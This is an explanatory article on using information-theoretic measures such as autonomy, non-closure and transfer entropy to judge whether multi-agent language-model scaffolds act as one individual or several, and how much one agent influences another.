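# Measuring Individuality in Multi-Agent Language-Model Scaffolds

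## What is a multi-agent scaffold, and why ask whether it is one individual?

A multi-agent scaffold is software that runs several language-model agents on one task. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold is the ordinary program around it, which writes the prompts, runs the tools, keeps notes between calls and passes messages between agents. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the pieces to subagents and combines their results. Such systems are now in everyday use. Weber (2026) found in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the coding agents of four major providers share one design, a loop that delegates work to subagents.

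People speak of such a system in the singular ("the coding agent broke the build") and in the plural ("the reviewer missed it but the tester caught it"), usually without noticing the switch. The question is whether the system behaves as one integrated individual or as several semi-autonomous ones. Information theory offers a way to measure this, because it quantifies how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The answer matters to overseers, who need to know where to look and which part to correct when something goes wrong. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a supervised hierarchy concentrates responsibility and simplifies rollback, whereas collaboration among peers complicates provenance, the record of which agent contributed what.

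### One task, step by step

*Subagents in the SDK*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, gives a simple example. A user asks for a security review of an authentication module, the part of a program that checks who is logging in. The developer has defined two subagents. The code reviewer can read and search files but cannot change them, and the test runner can also run commands.

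The user's instruction arrives in the orchestrator's context window, the text that the model can use when it writes its next words. To delegate, the orchestrator writes a call to a tool named Agent, giving the name of a subagent and a prompt for it. The scaffold, not the model, then reads the call and starts the subagent.

Each subagent then works in its own context window, which engineers call context isolation. The new window holds the subagent's system prompt (the standing instructions that fix its role), the prompt from the orchestrator, the definitions of its tools and usually a file of project notes. It does not include the conversation so far, the results of the orchestrator's tool calls or the orchestrator's own system prompt. If the user mentioned earlier that the login code had moved to another folder, the code reviewer has that information only if the orchestrator puts it in the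 prompt.

The subagent runs a loop inside its window. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026), a paper on a software framework for agents, describes this loop. The program sends the model a message, receives a reply, executes any tool calls in it, and sends back the results. It repeats these steps until a reply contains no tool calls or a fixed number of rounds runs out. The code reviewer might search for every place where the code compares passwords, open those files, and search again based on what they contain. Meanwhile, the test runner runs the tests and reads the failures.

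Each subagent sends only its final message back to the orchestrator. Anthropic points out that a subagent can go through dozens of files without their content accumulating in the main conversation. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a subagent typically returns a concise summary, relevant artifacts such as files or references, and error messages or logs if the work failed. The orchestrator reads both reports and writes the combined answer. It may condense the reports again as it does so, in which case the user reads text that has been summarized twice.

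This compression loses information. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) contrast a single agent, which has access to one unified memory at every step, with multiple agents, which have to compress their shared context into messages. The loss matters for individuality because it leaves each subagent with a history that can shape its next step and that nothing else in the system contains.

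Larger systems repeat the same cycle many times. In the Research feature described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent saves its plan to a memory outside its context window, because the system cuts off the window if it exceeds 200,000 tokens (word fragments). The lead agent starts several subagents, reads their findings and either starts more or stops, after which a separate agent adds the citations. At that time, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them midway, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. By default, subagents in the current toolkit run in the background, and those with a messaging tool start with a list of the other named agents in the session, so some subagents can now communicate with one another.

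### The hub and the message board

An agent collective has no hub. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) presents one, DELM, for long programming tasks. Its agents claim work from a queue, see what their peers are working on, and append their findings to a shared record, where they can also correct earlier entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which agents modify a shared state that others observe, and order comes from many local steps instead of a global plan.

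Under this design, nobody would assign the tasks in the security review. One agent posts a note on the board that a password check looks weak. Another agent that is free reads the note and writes a test. A third sees that the test passes and corrects the first note. The work would probably continue if any one agent were lost, but without the board the agents could not affect one another at all.

Many systems fall between the two designs. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), a central agent stays responsible for the whole task but posts its requests on a shared board instead of assigning them to particular agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's programming agent in which a lead agent creates tasks, teammates can claim them from a shared list, and all the agents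 write directly to each other's mailboxes. Central control still seems to be the norm. Weber reports that it dominated in 2025, though the evidence is published case studies from a single framework platform.

The way agents are coordinated matters even when the models are the same. Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budget fixed and varied the coordination structure and the capability of the model. Errors grew 17.2-fold when the agents worked independently and the system only pooled their outputs, but 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it. These figures measure performance, however, and a system can catch its errors well and still consist of loosely joined parts.

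### Why counting does not settle it

Counting model calls does not establish how many individuals a scaffold contains. Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system by its "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that perception, planning and action all take place in one sequential loop under one model instance. On their definition, the loop remains one agent even if it calls the model a hundred times and has it criticise its own drafts. Weber instead calls any prompt-and-response component an agent, with or without tools. In that survey, a copilot (an assistant that typically operates another application) makes two agent calls per task, while the number for a coding agent is open and unbounded. The count therefore depends on the length of the task, but a bug that takes more calls to fix does not add individuals.

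Processes, meaning separately running programs, are no better for deciding whether a scaffold is one individual. A display setting determines whether a Claude team runs inside the user's main terminal or with each teammate in its own pane.

Prompts look more promising, since on Weber's account the prompt constitutes the agent and the model behind it is in principle interchangeable, but a prompt doesn't determine which other agents can influence the one it defines. Anthropic lets a developer define a role once, such as a security reviewer, and use it either as a subagent that reports to an orchestrator or as a teammate that exchanges messages with its peers. In an interactive session with teams switched on, if the orchestrator gives a subagent a name, it launches as a teammate, even if the user never asked for a team. To see which agents can influence a subagent, one has to look at how its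 behaviour depends on the rest of the system.

Some subagents are close to being tools. For example, a subagent might receive a single file and report whether it is formatted correctly. Its input almost entirely determines its output, and there is little more reason to count it separately than to count a search function separately. Ruan and colleagues treat delegation as this kind of tool use. The orchestrator invokes a subagent through an explicit tool call and does not depend on how the subagent works internally.

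By contrast, a subagent of the Research feature runs a search, evaluates the results and refines its next query. By the tenth search, its next step depends on what it has already found as well as on what the lead agent asked for. This makes it semi-autonomous, meaning that its next state depends both on its own past and on input from the rest of the system.

Other subagents are hard to separate from the orchestrator at first. Anthropic's toolkit includes the "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. At the split, someone who knew the orchestrator's history would know nearly everything about the fork's. The two histories then diverge, because the fork's later tool results stay in its own context window. The degree of separation can therefore change within one run, and counting components would not detect that change.

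The parts of a scaffold can also depend on each other in a more practical way. The orchestrator in *AORCHESTRA* can only delegate or finish, so it cannot even open a file itself. It needs subagents to act on its environment, and they never start without it. The architecture diagram is consistent with calling the system either a manager with tools or a single worker made of several parts.

### Entropy and mutual information

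Going further requires a measure of how much one part's behaviour depends on another's. This mainly involves three quantities from information theory, each calculated from probabilities and expressed in bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values that X can take. A fair coin has two values with probability ½ each, so its entropy is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

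Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, suppose a friend calls out the result of a fair coin toss. If the friend is always right, no uncertainty remains and the call carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend errs one time in ten, whichever side came up, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the call carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the friend guesses blindly, the call carries 0 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning it has the same value whether we infer the coin from the call or the call from the coin, so it cannot alone show which of two agents influenced the other.

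Conditional mutual information is what Y adds about X for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Let Z be the call of the friend who errs one time in ten, and let Y be a note by a second person, who cannot see the coin and writes down what the friend said. The note alone carries 0.53 bits about the coin, the same as the call, but it adds 0 bits for someone who heard the call. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose X and Y are two fair coin tosses and Z is whether they match. Y alone gives no information about X, but someone who knows Z can work out X from Y, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

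Conditioning matters for scaffolds because their agents have so much in common from the start. Two subagents may write similar reports because both received the same instruction. The plain mutual information between the reports would then be high, and conditioning on the instruction removes the part that the instruction explains. The probabilities for coins are known, but researchers have to estimate those for messages between agents from records of many steps or runs.

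### Individuals, agents and conscious beings

In these terms, an individual is a set of processes whose future can be predicted from its own past, with little added by information about its surroundings. That added information is the conditional mutual information between the surroundings and the system's next state, given its present state. Closure and autonomy are more exact versions of this idea. Because the amount of added information varies, individuality is a matter of degree, and a scaffold might have a good deal of it while its subagents have some too.

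Calling something an individual in this sense means only that its organisation is predictable, which is much less than the word suggests in ordinary speech. A whirlpool has no goals, but it qualifies to some extent, because its shape a second later is largely predictable from its shape now, even though the water in it keeps changing. An agent in Weber's sense is a component with a prompt, so the scaffold's records are enough to count the agents, but how many individuals they form is an empirical question. An agent can pursue a goal, in the sense that its prompt states an objective and its actions tend towards it, and still qualify only weakly as an individual if nearly everything it does next depends on the orchestrator's latest message.

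The three formulas use only the probabilities of messages and actions, so a high score would not be evidence that a scaffold is conscious.

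## What makes a set of processes an individual, in information theory?

The theory behind this definition comes from biology, where the usual signs of an individual often fail. Most worker ants never reproduce, and a virus cannot copy itself without a host cell's machinery. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) wanted a test that did not depend on membranes or genes, one that visitors to an unfamiliar planet could apply while knowing very little about the life there. They proposed that an individual is whatever carries information from its own past into its own future. Their 2020 revision, published under the same title, uses much the same mathematics but renames some of the quantities.

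The theory divides the world into a system, S, and its environment, E. The system's next state, S', depends on the present states of both and possibly on chance. In a scaffold, S could be a subagent and E its orchestrator, if we ignore everything else for now.

### Two ways to split the same information

Someone who knows both present states can predict S' to the extent of

I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E)

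Suppose an observer learns S first and E second. Learning S lowers the uncertainty from H(S') to H(S'|S), and learning E lowers it again to H(S'|S,E). The total is the sum of the two reductions:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S) = A* + nC

A* is the system's autonomy, the information that its present state carries about its next one. Non-closure, nC, is the information that the environment adds about that next state. When nC is 0, the system is informationally closed. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains this as meaning, roughly, that one can describe the system without mentioning its environment.

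The observer could equally well learn E first:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E)

The last term, A, is a second measure of autonomy. It is the information that the system's state adds when the environment's state is already known.

The two measures differ because S and E may carry some of the same information about S'. A* counts that overlap as the system's, while A counts it as the environment's. According to *Autonomy* (2008), an earlier paper whose authors include three of the theory's five, A works well if the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act synergistically, and A* is the right choice if the system fully controls its environment. If the system and environment influence each other, as orchestrators and subagents usually do, it is ambiguous which one produced the correlation.

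Since both sums equal the same total, A* + nC = A + I(S';E), and therefore

A* − A = I(S';E) − nC

Krakauer and colleagues call this difference non-trivial informational closure. A system that is independent of its environment is closed only trivially. The difference is large when the environment alone predicts the system well but adds nothing once the system's own state is known. The environment can still act on a closed system, provided the system's present state already predicts those influences.

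### Four one-bit cases

The smallest possible example has two bits. Let S be a subagent's current verdict on a piece of code, safe or unsafe, and let E be a one-bit message from the orchestrator. Each bit is equally likely to take either value. In the first three cases below, the orchestrator's bit is a new coin toss at every step.

In the kept-bit case, the subagent ignores the message and keeps its verdict. Its present state determines its next one, so A* is 1 bit. The message adds no further information, so nC is 0. Knowing the message doesn't help predict the verdict either, so the whole bit comes from S and A is 1 bit.

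**Copied bit.** The subagent adopts whatever verdict the message contains. Its present verdict came from the previous message, which is independent of the current one, so A* is 0. The current message fully determines the next verdict, so nC is 1 and A is 0.

**Exclusive-or.** The message now means "keep your verdict" or "reverse it". This is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Neither the current verdict nor the message alone predicts the next verdict better than chance, but together they determine it. A* is therefore 0, while nC and A are both 1.

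**Shared bit.** The subagent and the orchestrator start each run with the same verdict, "safe" in half of the runs and "unsafe" in the other half, and never change it. The subagent's state predicts its own future perfectly, so A* is 1 and nC is 0. The orchestrator's state predicts the subagent's future just as well, so A is 0.

| Case | S' | A* | nC | A | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept bit | S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
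| Copied bit | E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shared bit | S, which equals E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A* and A together separate the four, but no single column does. In the exclusive-or row, the environment-first split attributes more to the system than A* does, although A* was meant to favor the system. This happens because the useful information is in the combination of verdict and message, and each split attributes it to whichever of the two the observer learns second.

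The probabilities have to come from many runs. Within a single run, a bit that never changes has an entropy of 0, so A* would be 0 even if the subagent holding that bit were completely self-contained.

Real subagents fall somewhere between these extremes. Krakauer and colleagues studied the middle ground with two binary units whose next states are partly random. The odds of the system's next state depend on three coupling strengths, which weight its own state, the environment's state and the product of the two. Increasing only one of them moves the system towards the kept bit, the copied bit or the exclusive-or (with its labels swapped), respectively. A* and A were highest when the first two couplings were strong and the third was zero, and with a random environment they were then indistinguishable. The two measures diverged as the third coupling grew. A* persisted only where the system's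 coupling to its own state was strong, whereas A was clearest where the first two couplings were weak.

They also tried an environment with memory, whose state stays the same from one step to the next about 98% of the time. If a subagent only copied an orchestrator that behaved this way, A* would be about 0.87 bits, nC about 0.13 and A 0. The subagent has no memory of its own, but it looks autonomous by A* because the orchestrator seldom changes its message.

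### Organisms, colonies and tornadoes

In the 2020 version, A* measures organismal individuality, A measures colonial individuality, and nC measures environmentally determined individuality. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, Krakauer gives mammals and birds as examples of organismal individuals. The colonial kind might include an ant colony or a spiderweb, which the environment partly sustains. His example of the environmentally determined kind is a tornado, which dissipates when the temperature and moisture are wrong.

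The two versions attach these names to different measures. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues associated single organisms with A and colonies with A* − A, which they expected to be high where individual and environment combine synergistically. But synergy lowers A* − A. For exclusive-or, the purest synergy that two bits allow, it is −1. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, which applies the same measures to artificial agents that learn by trial and error, correctly interprets a positive value as showing how far the agent models regularities in its environment and a negative value as indicating synergy. The published version uses A for colonies and defines A* − A as shared minus synergistic information.

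The reading of nC changed even more. The preprint took a high value as a sign that the researcher had picked the wrong unit and was studying poorly integrated parts. The published version treats it as a kind of individuality in its own right. Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, argues that it should not count as one, because nC measures a relation between the environment and the system, whereas individuality concerns the system's relation to its own future. A low nC is not enough to establish individuality either, since a subagent that tossed a private coin for each verdict would have an nC and an A* of 0. The preprint's reading seems more useful for scaffolds, because the behaviour of a subagent with a high nC and a low A* cannot be explained without the orchestrator.

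Appealing to autonomy does not settle the matter either. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared a range of candidate measures of autonomy on small artificial agents evolved to navigate, and found no consensus on a rigorous definition.

### Moving the boundary

So far we have drawn the boundary around the subagent, but the theory is meant to find boundaries. To find one, we move variables from the environment into the system and recalculate. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the larger system includes more of the individual.

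If the boundary includes the orchestrator, we predict the pair (S',E') from the pair (S,E). With fresh random messages, the joint A* is 1 bit for the kept bit, the copied bit and the exclusive-or. For the kept bit, adding the orchestrator gains nothing, because the subagent alone already had an A* of 1 bit. For the copied bit and the exclusive-or, A* rises from 0 to 1 bit and nC falls from 1 bit to 0, so the pair contains a regularity that the subagent alone does not.

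Non-closure falls to 0 there only because nothing remains outside the pair. In general, enlarging the system removes the flow that has become internal and adds any flow from the remaining environment into the newly included part. In a working scaffold, if the system includes the orchestrator as well as the subagent, the orchestrator's messages to the subagent no longer count as outside influence, but the user's instructions to the orchestrator do. If those instructions are frequent and unpredictable, the larger system can be less closed than the subagent alone.

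Autonomy has a more awkward property, which is that it never falls as the boundary grows. When E joins the system,

joint A* = A* + I(E';S|S') + I(S',E';E|S)

and neither of the added terms can be negative. The same holds for A. Followed blindly, the measure would extend the boundary to the whole scaffold, then to the user, and then to anything else with a predictable future.

In the preprint, Krakauer and colleagues proposed stopping at the largest set whose prediction of its own future no longer improves when something is added. In their example, adding another individual's limbs to an organism would hardly help predict the organism. But joint A* also counts how well the added part predicts itself. Two subagents that work on unrelated tasks and each keep one bit have a joint A* of 2 bits, twice what either has alone, although neither affects the other. Autonomy alone therefore does not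 reject this merger. The double criterion does, because nC was already 0 and cannot fall.

The 2020 paper concedes that its autonomy measures cannot locate precise boundaries and that doing so would require a penalty for system size, but it does not specify one. Bourrat suggests dividing the score by the system's entropy, so that a system gets no credit merely for having more possible states. Applied to A*, this works well on the one-bit cases. The subagent with the kept bit scores 1 alone and ½ together with the orchestrator, whose random bit adds entropy but no predictability. For the copied bit and the exclusive-or, the score rises from 0 for the subagent alone to ½ for the two together. But Bourrat notes that systems with very few states can score high, so a subagent that only returned "pass" or "fail" might score higher than one that wrote detailed reports. Bourrat proposes a minimum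 entropy to exclude such cases, but leaves the observer to choose it.

Dividing by entropy still leaves some ties. With the shared bit, the subagent and the pair both score 1, because an exact copy adds neither entropy nor predictability. Half of an organism may likewise score as high as the whole. Bourrat tentatively suggests accepting only the coarsest description that has the highest score. Taken literally, that rule would also merge the two unrelated subagents, since together they are as predictable per bit as each is alone.

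Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applied a size correction. They ran 10,000 simulations of an ecosystem at each of several mutation rates, using a model where each species' chance of reproducing depends on the others present. They calculated A* for groups of different sizes and normalised it by group size. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. Near the rate at which stable populations break down, single species scored highest. When every species interacted with every other at the same strength, nothing larger than a pair emerged. With a stopping rule, then, the measure can identify a boundary that nobody built into the system and detect its loss, at least in a simulation that researchers can repeat as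 often as they want. In 2020, Quanta Magazine had reported that the researchers behind the theory were still nowhere near usable algorithms.

### Variables and timescales

Before any of this, researchers have to decide which variables to record. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n recorded variables into a system and an environment. For 20 variables, that is more than a million ways, without counting the different sets of variables that could have been recorded.

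The choice of variables can change the measured individuality even when the behaviour stays the same. In the exclusive-or case, suppose the researcher records whether the subagent's verdict has just changed instead of the verdict itself. The change depends only on the orchestrator's last message, so the new variable behaves exactly like the copied bit, and A drops from 1 to 0. The choice of variables also matters in the simulated ecosystem, where Rajpal and colleagues deliberately represented a group's environment by a single number, the total population of all the other species. They measured the environment's influence on the group by transfer entropy, which equals nC at one-step memory, so that measurement omits whatever the total leaves out.

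The result depends just as much on timescale. The subagent that copies a slow-changing orchestrator has an A* of 0.87 bits from one step to the next. If the researcher records only every hundredth step, the message is almost as likely to differ from the last recorded one as to match it, and A* is less than 0.001 bits. A trace of single tool calls and a trace of finished tasks could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same scaffold.

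Krakauer and colleagues accept both points. They write that regularities are unlikely to show up over very short or very long timescales, and that researchers can seldom know the right variables in advance. They propose that researchers try many partitions and timescales, keep those that carry information forward, and treat the results of this search as the evidence. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it makes a single score hard to interpret without the alternatives that the researcher tried.

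Bourrat describes another way to limit the choice, from Libby and colleagues, who also limit the computation available for prediction. They modelled two species of fungi and two of algae that can form lichens. When computing power is scarce, it can be better to track the lichens instead of their parts, despite a small loss of accuracy. By that standard, a team of agents would count as an individual if treating it as one saved enough computation to justify the lost accuracy.

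### Predictable, but not necessarily causal or alive

All these quantities measure association. Bourrat objects that if an individual propagates information, its earlier states should cause its later ones, and A* does not guarantee that. For example, the successive states of the subagent that copies a slow-changing orchestrator resemble each other only because the subagent keeps receiving the same message.

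Bourrat's alternative is to set S from outside and measure how much information the chosen value gives about S'. This causal score is 0 bits for the copying subagent, however slowly the orchestrator changes, and 1 for the kept bit. For the shared bit, the score is 1 if the subagent stores the verdict itself and 0 if it rereads the verdict from the orchestrator at every step. An undisturbed trace is identical in both cases.

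According to Bourrat, A equals this causal measure in Krakauer's simple model, though not in general. The one-bit cases suggest that the equality holds even more narrowly than that. In the exclusive-or case, A is 1, but if someone sets the verdict and the message is an unknown coin toss, the next verdict is also a coin toss, so the causal score is 0. *Autonomy*, written much earlier by some of the theory's developers, includes a causal measure for systems whose interaction structure is known, but acknowledges that synergy is still a problem because neither side alone is then the cause.

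A high causal score does not show that a system is alive or has a purpose, just as a whirlpool's predictability does not. Maxwell Ramstead, then a researcher at McGill University, told Quanta Magazine that the theory has no way to distinguish living things from systems such as hurricanes. In his view, it misses how an organism maintains its own boundary.

Krakauer and his colleagues partly embrace this breadth, and Krakauer accepts companies, cities, artificial intelligence and even theories as possible individuals. But they also require robustness, meaning that an individual should have some means of correcting errors and limiting deviations from its normal state. They say this helps to separate biological individuals from merely physical ones. None of their formulas includes robustness. In the one-bit cases, A* is 1 whether a subagent keeps its verdict because it checks the code again at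 each step or because nothing ever disturbs the file that stores the verdict. Distinguishing the two would require corrupting the verdict and seeing whether the subagent restores it.

### Degrees and nesting

Many of these difficulties come from expecting the theory to identify a single individual with a single boundary. In the theory, however, individuality comes in degrees and can occur at any level of organisation, and one individual can contain others, as a body contains cells.

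In a slightly larger example, the subagent has two bits. It always keeps one unchanged and updates the other by exclusive-or with a fresh message from the orchestrator. This subagent is semi-autonomous, with an A* of 1 bit out of an entropy of 2, a ratio of ½, and an nC of 1. The subagent and orchestrator together have a joint A* of 2 bits out of an entropy of 3, a ratio of ⅔. The subagent and the pair that contains it are therefore both individuals to some degree, the pair somewhat more so.

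If the subagent keeps nine bits instead of one, as it might after a long search whose results stay in its context window, its own ratio rises to 9/10 and the pair's rises to 10/11. The orchestrator's influence over the same single bit is unchanged, but including the orchestrator in the system hardly improves the ratio.

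## How is the influence of one agent on another measured?

Non-closure compares a system with everything around it. An overseer often has a narrower question, such as how much the orchestrator's messages affect the code reviewer, and needs the same comparison for two named agents. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), introduced a measure for this called transfer entropy. Let X be the present state of one agent (the target), X' its next state, and Y the present state of another agent (the source). The transfer entropy from Y to X is

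T(Y→X) = I(X';Y|X) = H(X'|X) − H(X'|X,Y)

Transfer entropy is the number of bits that the source's state adds to a prediction of the target that already uses the target's own state. If X is a subagent and Y is its whole environment, transfer entropy equals nC.

Researchers had previously used the time-delayed mutual information, I(X';Y), which does not condition on X's own past. Schreiber objected that it also counts agreement that comes from a shared history. He simulated a chain of 100 simple equations, each of which depended only on its neighbour on one side. At some coupling strengths, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbours were then exchanging no new information, and the transfer entropy between them was 0, but the delayed mutual information was 1 bit. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with 0 at every strength, while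 the delayed mutual information often was not.

### A subagent that obeys some of the time

Suppose an orchestrator sends a new random bit each round. With probability p, the subagent outputs that bit. Otherwise, it repeats its last output.

An observer who knows only the last output should expect a repeat with probability 1 − p/2, because the subagent repeats itself whenever it disobeys and also in half of the rounds in which it obeys. Let h(q) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The uncertainty about the next output is then h(p/2). Without any knowledge it would be 1 bit, so the subagent's self-prediction is

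I(X';X) = 1 − h(p/2)

Now let the observer see the order as well. In half of the rounds the order matches the last output, and the next output is certain. In the other half the subagent switches with probability p, which leaves an uncertainty of h(p). The average is h(p)/2, and therefore

T(Y→X) = h(p/2) − h(p)/2

| p | Self-prediction | Transfer entropy | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
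| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1 bit, the entropy of the output. The top and bottom rows are the kept bit and the copied bit from the previous section. In the rows between them, the subagent is semi-autonomous, meaning that an observer needs both its past and the orchestrator's order to best predict its output. The last column is the uncertainty about whether the subagent will obey this time, which neither agent's past reduces.

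The scores are not proportional to how often the subagent obeys. A subagent that obeys half of its orders scores 0.31 bits, not 0.5. At p = 0.8, the subagent still ignores one order in five, but its last output is almost useless for predicting its next one, because it repeats itself only 60% of the time.

The score also depends on how the orchestrator behaves. The subagent in the previous section that always copied a slow-changing orchestrator had an nC of about 0.13 bits, less than half the score of a subagent that obeys every second fresh order. Transfer entropy measures the influence that an orchestrator exercised during the recorded rounds, so an orchestrator with complete control can score low because it seldom changed its instructions.

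The transfer entropy from the subagent to the orchestrator is 0 in this example, because the orchestrator's bits are random whatever the subagent does. It could be higher if the orchestrator read each output before choosing the next order. Each pair of agents therefore has two transfer entropy scores, one for each direction, but only one mutual information score.

### Longer memories and third parties

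Agents remember more than their last state. The general form of transfer entropy uses the last k states of the target and the last l states of the source:

T(Y→X) = I(X_{t+1}; Y_t^{(l)} | X_t^{(k)})

The same extension applies to self-prediction. When self-prediction covers the agent's recorded past, *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it active information storage.

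If k is too short, the effect of the target's own memory is measured as influence from the source. Suppose a subagent alternates between two files and never changes its verdict on either, so each verdict equals the one from two rounds earlier. The orchestrator quotes the previous round's verdict, and the subagent ignores the quotation. Calculated over many runs with different verdicts, the transfer entropy from the orchestrator to the subagent is 1 bit with k = 1 and 0 with k = 2. If l is too short, the calculation misses the influence of an order that takes effect only after a delay.

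For this reason, *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) generally recommends letting k grow without limit. No real trace is long enough for that, because even with one-bit states, a history of length 10 has 1,024 possible values, and the researcher needs several examples of each. Schreiber usually preferred l = 1 because it made the computation easier.

Most scaffolds also contain more than two agents. Conditional transfer entropy adds the past of a third party, Z, to what the observer already knows:

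T(Y→X|Z) = I(X';Y|X,Z)

Schreiber had already suggested this for cases where a known influence drives both sides. In the following cases, A sends fresh random bits, B is the third party, and C is the target. We use histories long enough to cover any delay.

| How C chooses its output | Transfer from A | Transfer from A, given B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A, while B is unrelated | 1 | 1 |
| Copies B, which copied A | 1 | 0 |
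| Copies a bit that A and B both send | 1 | 0 |
| Reports whether A's and B's bits differ | 0 | 1 |

Conditioning works as intended in the second row, where A affects C only through B. In the third row it removes too much. A and B each add nothing once we know the other, so both conditional scores are 0 even though C follows the order every time. Williams and Beer (2011) point out in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* that observation alone cannot establish which of two synchronised sources is driving the target. In the last row, the plain measure is the one that misses A's influence completely. It is therefore worth computing both versions, though neither can correct for a common cause that the trace does not contain.

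Estimating transfer entropy from data introduces further errors. In *Empirical Discovery of Multi-Scale Transfer of Information in Dynamical Systems*, Curtis and Bollt (2025) tested a widely available program on six variables whose equations they knew. The program chooses the delays by repeatedly adding the past value that most improves the prediction, then discarding those that fail a significance test. It found the one link between the two halves of the system, with a transfer entropy of 0.31, but also reported a false link to a variable one step further downstream, with a score of 0.02. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and Curtis and Bollt got the best results by rejecting these automatically. The false link was easy to spot here because its score was much lower than the real one's, but nobody has the true equations for a scaffold to check the results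 against.

### From bits to text

With one-bit agents, we can count how often each combination of states occurs, but a fifty-word message has so many possible values that the same one may never occur twice. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) instead take the probabilities from a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. They call the resulting measure semantic transfer entropy.

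The language model first reads the conversation up to the target's next message and scores that message as it was actually written. It then scores the same message again, but this time the program blocks attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) from the new message to the source's recent messages. The estimate is the average difference:

log₂ p(message | target's past, source, others) − log₂ p(message | target's past, others)

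Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives bits per token. For example, if the model gives a word a probability of 1/4 when it can see the source's messages and 1/16 when it can't, that word contributes 2 bits. The contribution is negative if the messages make the word harder to predict. The average over all messages estimates the conditional mutual information, provided the model's probabilities are accurate.

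Deleting the source's messages would shift the position of everything after them and change how the model represents the later text. Blocking attention to them keeps the sequence intact but doesn't remove all of their influence. Suppose the source suggested a name for a function three turns ago and the target has used it since. The target's earlier messages still contain the name, so the measurement attributes little of the next use to the source's suggestion.

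The block also works only on layers that use attention. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested this on three models that read other agents' answers. In two of them, every layer uses attention, and a complete block removed at least as much of the messages' influence as replacing the messages with filler did. The third was a hybrid model in which 24 of 32 layers carry context forward in another way, and the block removed only 80%. Semantic transfer entropy computed with a hybrid model may therefore be too low.

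Goodall and colleagues first tried the measure on synthetic dialogues. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano wrote 3,000 conversations of 20 turns each, in which two speakers started from opposing views on art, politics, food, science or morality. The prompt made each speaker either cognitively flexible or rigid. Meta's LLaMA 3.2-3B then scored the text. Transfer averaged 0.52 bits per token from flexible speakers and 0.46 from rigid ones. The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the standard deviation among conversations, which was nearly 0.4. In conversations between a flexible and a rigid speaker, scoring with two other models gave a difference in the same direction with a similar effect size.

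The listener's style had no independent effect in the main analysis, though one might expect it to matter more than the speaker's, since a rigid listener should ignore what others say. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both parts of each conversation in response to a single prompt, so no separate agent was listening. The result shows that the measure picks up a difference in written style, but not that it can detect one agent's influence on another.

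The second experiment used 300 dialogues from an existing collection, in which one real person tried to persuade another to give money to charity. Transfer from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, against 0.05 in the other direction, and was the larger of the two in 98% of the conversations. The asymmetry remained when Goodall and colleagues controlled for the length of messages and how predictable they were in general.

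A high score did not mean successful persuasion. The donation data were too uneven to give a useful correlation. Personal stories, which might be expected to persuade people, were associated with lower transfer, perhaps because a story about the persuader's own life does little to help predict the other person's reply. In another experiment with 133 counselling sessions, transfer from therapist to client was about twice as high in low-quality sessions as in high-quality ones (1.62 against 0.76). Only 23 sessions were low-quality, but the result fits the theory behind that style of counselling, in which good therapists follow the client's lead.

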